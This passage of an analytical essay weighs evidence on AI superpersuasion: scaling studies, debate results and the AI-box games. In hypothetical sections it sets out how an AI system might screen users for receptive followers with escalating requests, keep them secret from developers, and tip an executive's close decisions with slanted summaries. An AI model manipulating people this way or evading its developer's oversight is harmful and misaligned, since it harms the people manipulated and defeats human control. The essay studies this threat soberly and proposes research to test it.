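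A more exotic argument is that some string of words might trigger a particular act in a person, much as changing a few pixels in a photograph of a cat can make an image-recognition program label it a lorry. Researchers typically find such pixels by inspecting the program's inner workings or testing many versions of the picture on it. An attacker can't do either to a person, who would remember the first strange message when the second one arrived.

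An attacker could instead build a simulation of Maria and test arguments on it. This might help, but the simulation would need a lot of accurate information about her. Giving models only a few personal details about someone has made them barely more persuasive.

### How persuasion grows with capability

Early research found that bigger models persuade better, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) measured how much single written messages from models of different sizes changed people's opinions. Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), so going from 1 billion to 10 billion added about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most capable models, were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their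 size. The study suggested that the persuasiveness of single messages might soon reach a ceiling.

The ceiling found for single messages was not a ceiling on persuasion in general, because conversations persuade people more than single messages do. Any ceiling found in today's typed conversations would probably also be exceeded with voice, video or months of contact.

Capability also depends on more than size. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training after a model was first built made it up to 51% more persuasive, and that better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. A tenfold increase in computing added only about 1.8 points, so at that rate a thousandfold increase would add about 5.4.

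Comparisons with humans show faster progress. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes a study by Durmus and colleagues in which Claude 3 wrote arguments nearly as persuasive as human ones, while the smaller Claude Instant 1.2 did clearly worse. By 2026, models were beating champion debaters. These studies used different formats and opponents, so they don't give a reliable rate of improvement.

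The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from how much it wrote, and a person can read only so much in one conversation. In a typical conversation, the AI wrote about 1,750 words (6 replies of 294 words). Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about seven minutes to read that, which is half the length of the conversation, and also needs time to think and type.

Factual claims may follow a similar pattern. At full speed, the AI made about three times as many claims as when the researchers slowed it down, and moved people about 4 points further. If each tripling adds the same amount, the AI would have to make about 110 claims, or nearly eight a minute, to move people another 4 points. Better-chosen claims could still help, and a spoken conversation might work differently.

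It may also be hard to train a model for lasting influence, because finding out whether someone is still doing what a chatbot wanted six months later takes six months. A computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds, by contrast, so a model can practise on millions of them. Researchers have already used opinion changes from short conversations to train a model to pick the most persuasive reply, so some sceptics go too far when they conclude that developers can't train models to persuade at all. Developers may therefore find it much easier to improve quick effects, most of which fade, than lasting ones.

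A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers another reason to expect slow progress. Human ancestors who could persuade others probably had more children, so evolution may have made us much better at persuasion than at mathematics, leaving AI less room to overtake us. It presumably also made us good at resisting persuasion. The argument is plausible, but it would have been just as plausible before models overtook the debaters, so we can't use it to work out where the limit is.

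### What the "AI box" games can show

People who believe in superpersuasion sometimes point to a role-playing game devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Others had told him that a dangerous AI would be safe on an isolated computer because nobody would have to let it out. One person plays the AI, another plays a gatekeeper, and they exchange typed messages for two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI.

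*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the game's rules. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release doesn't count if the AI player tricked the gatekeeper into it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full two hours.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports that he won his first two games, in which the gatekeepers stood to gain $10 and $20 by refusing to let the AI out. He then played three games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could beat them, winning the first and losing the other two. Tuxedage also reported two wins, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but later played two more games to find out whether the earlier success had been luck, and lost both.

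The wins do count against the common argument that an AI couldn't persuade people to release it because they can't imagine what it would say. Before playing, the second gatekeeper said he couldn't think of anything even a superhuman AI could say to make him release it. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't prove no convincing argument exists. The same objection applies to Caplan's confidence about himself, although he has far more at stake than $20.

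The games are very weak evidence about anything else. No AI system took part, and typing the phrase released nothing real, so the gatekeepers lost a small bet at most. The gatekeepers had also volunteered, and Tuxedage chose the opponents who bid the most money to play. Someone who pays $300 for a game may want an interesting experience more than a victory.

Yudkowsky's rules also keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell why anyone gave in. A gatekeeper might have released the AI because a win for the AI player would draw attention to a danger he cared about. One person who released it later wrote that he still favoured keeping dangerous systems isolated, so the AI player had apparently got him to act without changing his view.

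The games could understate the danger in some ways. A real system could have months instead of two hours, might be more capable than any player, and could offer real money. But a real gatekeeper could end the conversation and would know that the consequences were real.

### Searching for the receptive few

A system that can't persuade most people might still persuade somebody. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system could back many people at once, drop those who fail and help those who make progress. It points to people with "AI psychosis" as proof that existing chatbots can sway some adults, and predicts that more capable models will sway healthier adults.

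In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million of them would follow almost any instruction from a chatbot, that would be 1,200 people. The rate is invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real one, but the example shows why an average effect close to zero wouldn't prove that a system was harmless.

To use these 1,200 people, the system would first have to find them. A remarkably accurate test, one that recognised 99% of receptive people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, would find 1,188 of them, but it would also flag about 12 million people who weren't receptive. Only about one in 10,000 of the people it flagged would be receptive, and many of the others might complain if a chatbot asked them to commit a crime.

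The system could narrow the list with small, harmless requests. It might ask people to keep a diary, then to keep the diary secret, then to post something online, and continue only with those who agreed each time. Recruiters for spy agencies and violent groups work much the same way. Refusals would raise little suspicion because the requests would seem innocent. But someone who posts a message for a chatbot may refuse to do anything that could send them to prison.

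Nobody has yet found an easy way to recognise very receptive people. Knowing how much someone trusts AI helps only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues sorted participants into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological features. In 45 of those groups, the AI had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders of between 3.3 and 9.0 points. That comparison doesn't directly measure receptiveness, and a one-in-a-million minority wouldn't show up in such broad groups.

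The 1,200 people would also be scattered around the world. If Maria's firm has 10,000 employees and all of them use the chatbot, the chance that any of them is receptive at this rate is about 1%. An attacker who needs something from a particular firm would probably do better with a bribe. Receptive people would be more useful for work that anyone can do from anywhere, such as renting a server or spreading a message. An agent can already buy much of that with small payments, but devoted followers might work for nothing, take bigger risks and protect the system from questions.

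Directing them would be difficult too. A chatbot normally handles each conversation separately, without access to its conversations with other users, so the system would need a way to carry a plan from one conversation to the next. It would also have to get people with very different beliefs to serve the same goal. In the known cases of chatbot delusions, people followed many different ideas, not a shared goal. Many of their relationships also broke down, which tends to make families ask questions.

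Secrecy gets harder as the group grows. Suppose each follower has a 1% chance each month of telling someone who investigates. With 1,200 followers, about 12 would tell someone in the first month. With five followers, there would be about a 55% chance that nobody told for a year (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). A careful system would therefore do better with a few useful people than with a large movement.

A small group would also be hard for the chatbot's developer to spot. A random sample of 1.5 million users would contain only one or two of the 1,200. The developer would have to search almost everyone's conversations and know what to look for.

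The essay also reports a friend's objection that software stays open to the same attack until someone fixes it, whereas people notice strange events, warn each other and push back. The essay's answer is that revolutionaries such as Lenin failed for years before a crisis gave them an opportunity, and that an AI system could wait too. This is a fair point but a limited one, because we remember Lenin for succeeding, and many others with similar ambitions ended up in prison or obscurity. A system that backed hundreds of them would give the authorities hundreds of chances to discover it.

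### One person in a key post

A system could instead concentrate on persuading one powerful person. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests the heads of AI companies as possible targets, arguing that they expect AI to turn out well and tend to favour what they helped create. Their companies also reach vast numbers of people and supply models that write much of the world's software. The essay offers no evidence that these executives are easier to persuade than other people, and some of them have publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

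Searching for receptive people doesn't help a system that has to influence the holder of a particular post. The system would have to rely on time and access, which an executive gives it by asking it for advice every day.

Grigori Rasputin is a useful historical comparison. He had years of access to the last Russian empress and gained great influence over her, largely because she desperately wanted relief for her son's haemophilia and believed he could provide it. But he didn't win over the court, and in 1916 a group that included noblemen murdered him. Influence over one powerful person can do a lot of damage before other people react, but it often makes enemies.

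Modest persuasion would matter most when a decision is close. Suppose an executive is almost evenly split between releasing a model now and testing it for another month. A slanted summary of the evidence could tip her towards release, even though the same system could never persuade her to sabotage her own company. She could protect herself by getting advice from people who hadn't used the system to form their opinions.

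She would still refuse anything she clearly opposed, so this wouldn't be durable control. But a few close decisions, such as how much access to give the system, could affect many later ones.

### What each side predicts

Researchers could test several parts of this dispute.

| Study | Prediction if talk has a low ceiling | Prediction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new generation of models on the same issues and similar people | Gains shrink towards a fixed limit | Gains continue, even when replies are short and slow |
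| Ask for acts that carry a real cost | Better models do little better than a short written request | The gap widens as models improve |
| Assign people to chatbots with different views for six months | The effect soon levels off, then fades when contact ends | The effect keeps growing and outlasts the contact |
| Have different models persuade the same people on different subjects | Those who moved most the first time are not unusual the second time | A small group moves a long way every time |
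| Run AI-box games with randomly chosen gatekeepers, large prizes for refusing and published transcripts | Gatekeepers almost never give in | More capable models win more often |

The fourth study would be especially useful for judging the argument about receptive people. A system might be able to gather a stable group of followers by searching for such people if the same few change their minds dramatically on every topic, but it can't if the people who change their minds about one topic don't do so about the next.

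Even a large trial couldn't rule out a rate of one in a million. Researchers would have to test about 3 million people and find no cases before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was lower (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05). Only the companies that run the most popular chatbots have records of that many people, and they would need to let independent researchers examine those records.
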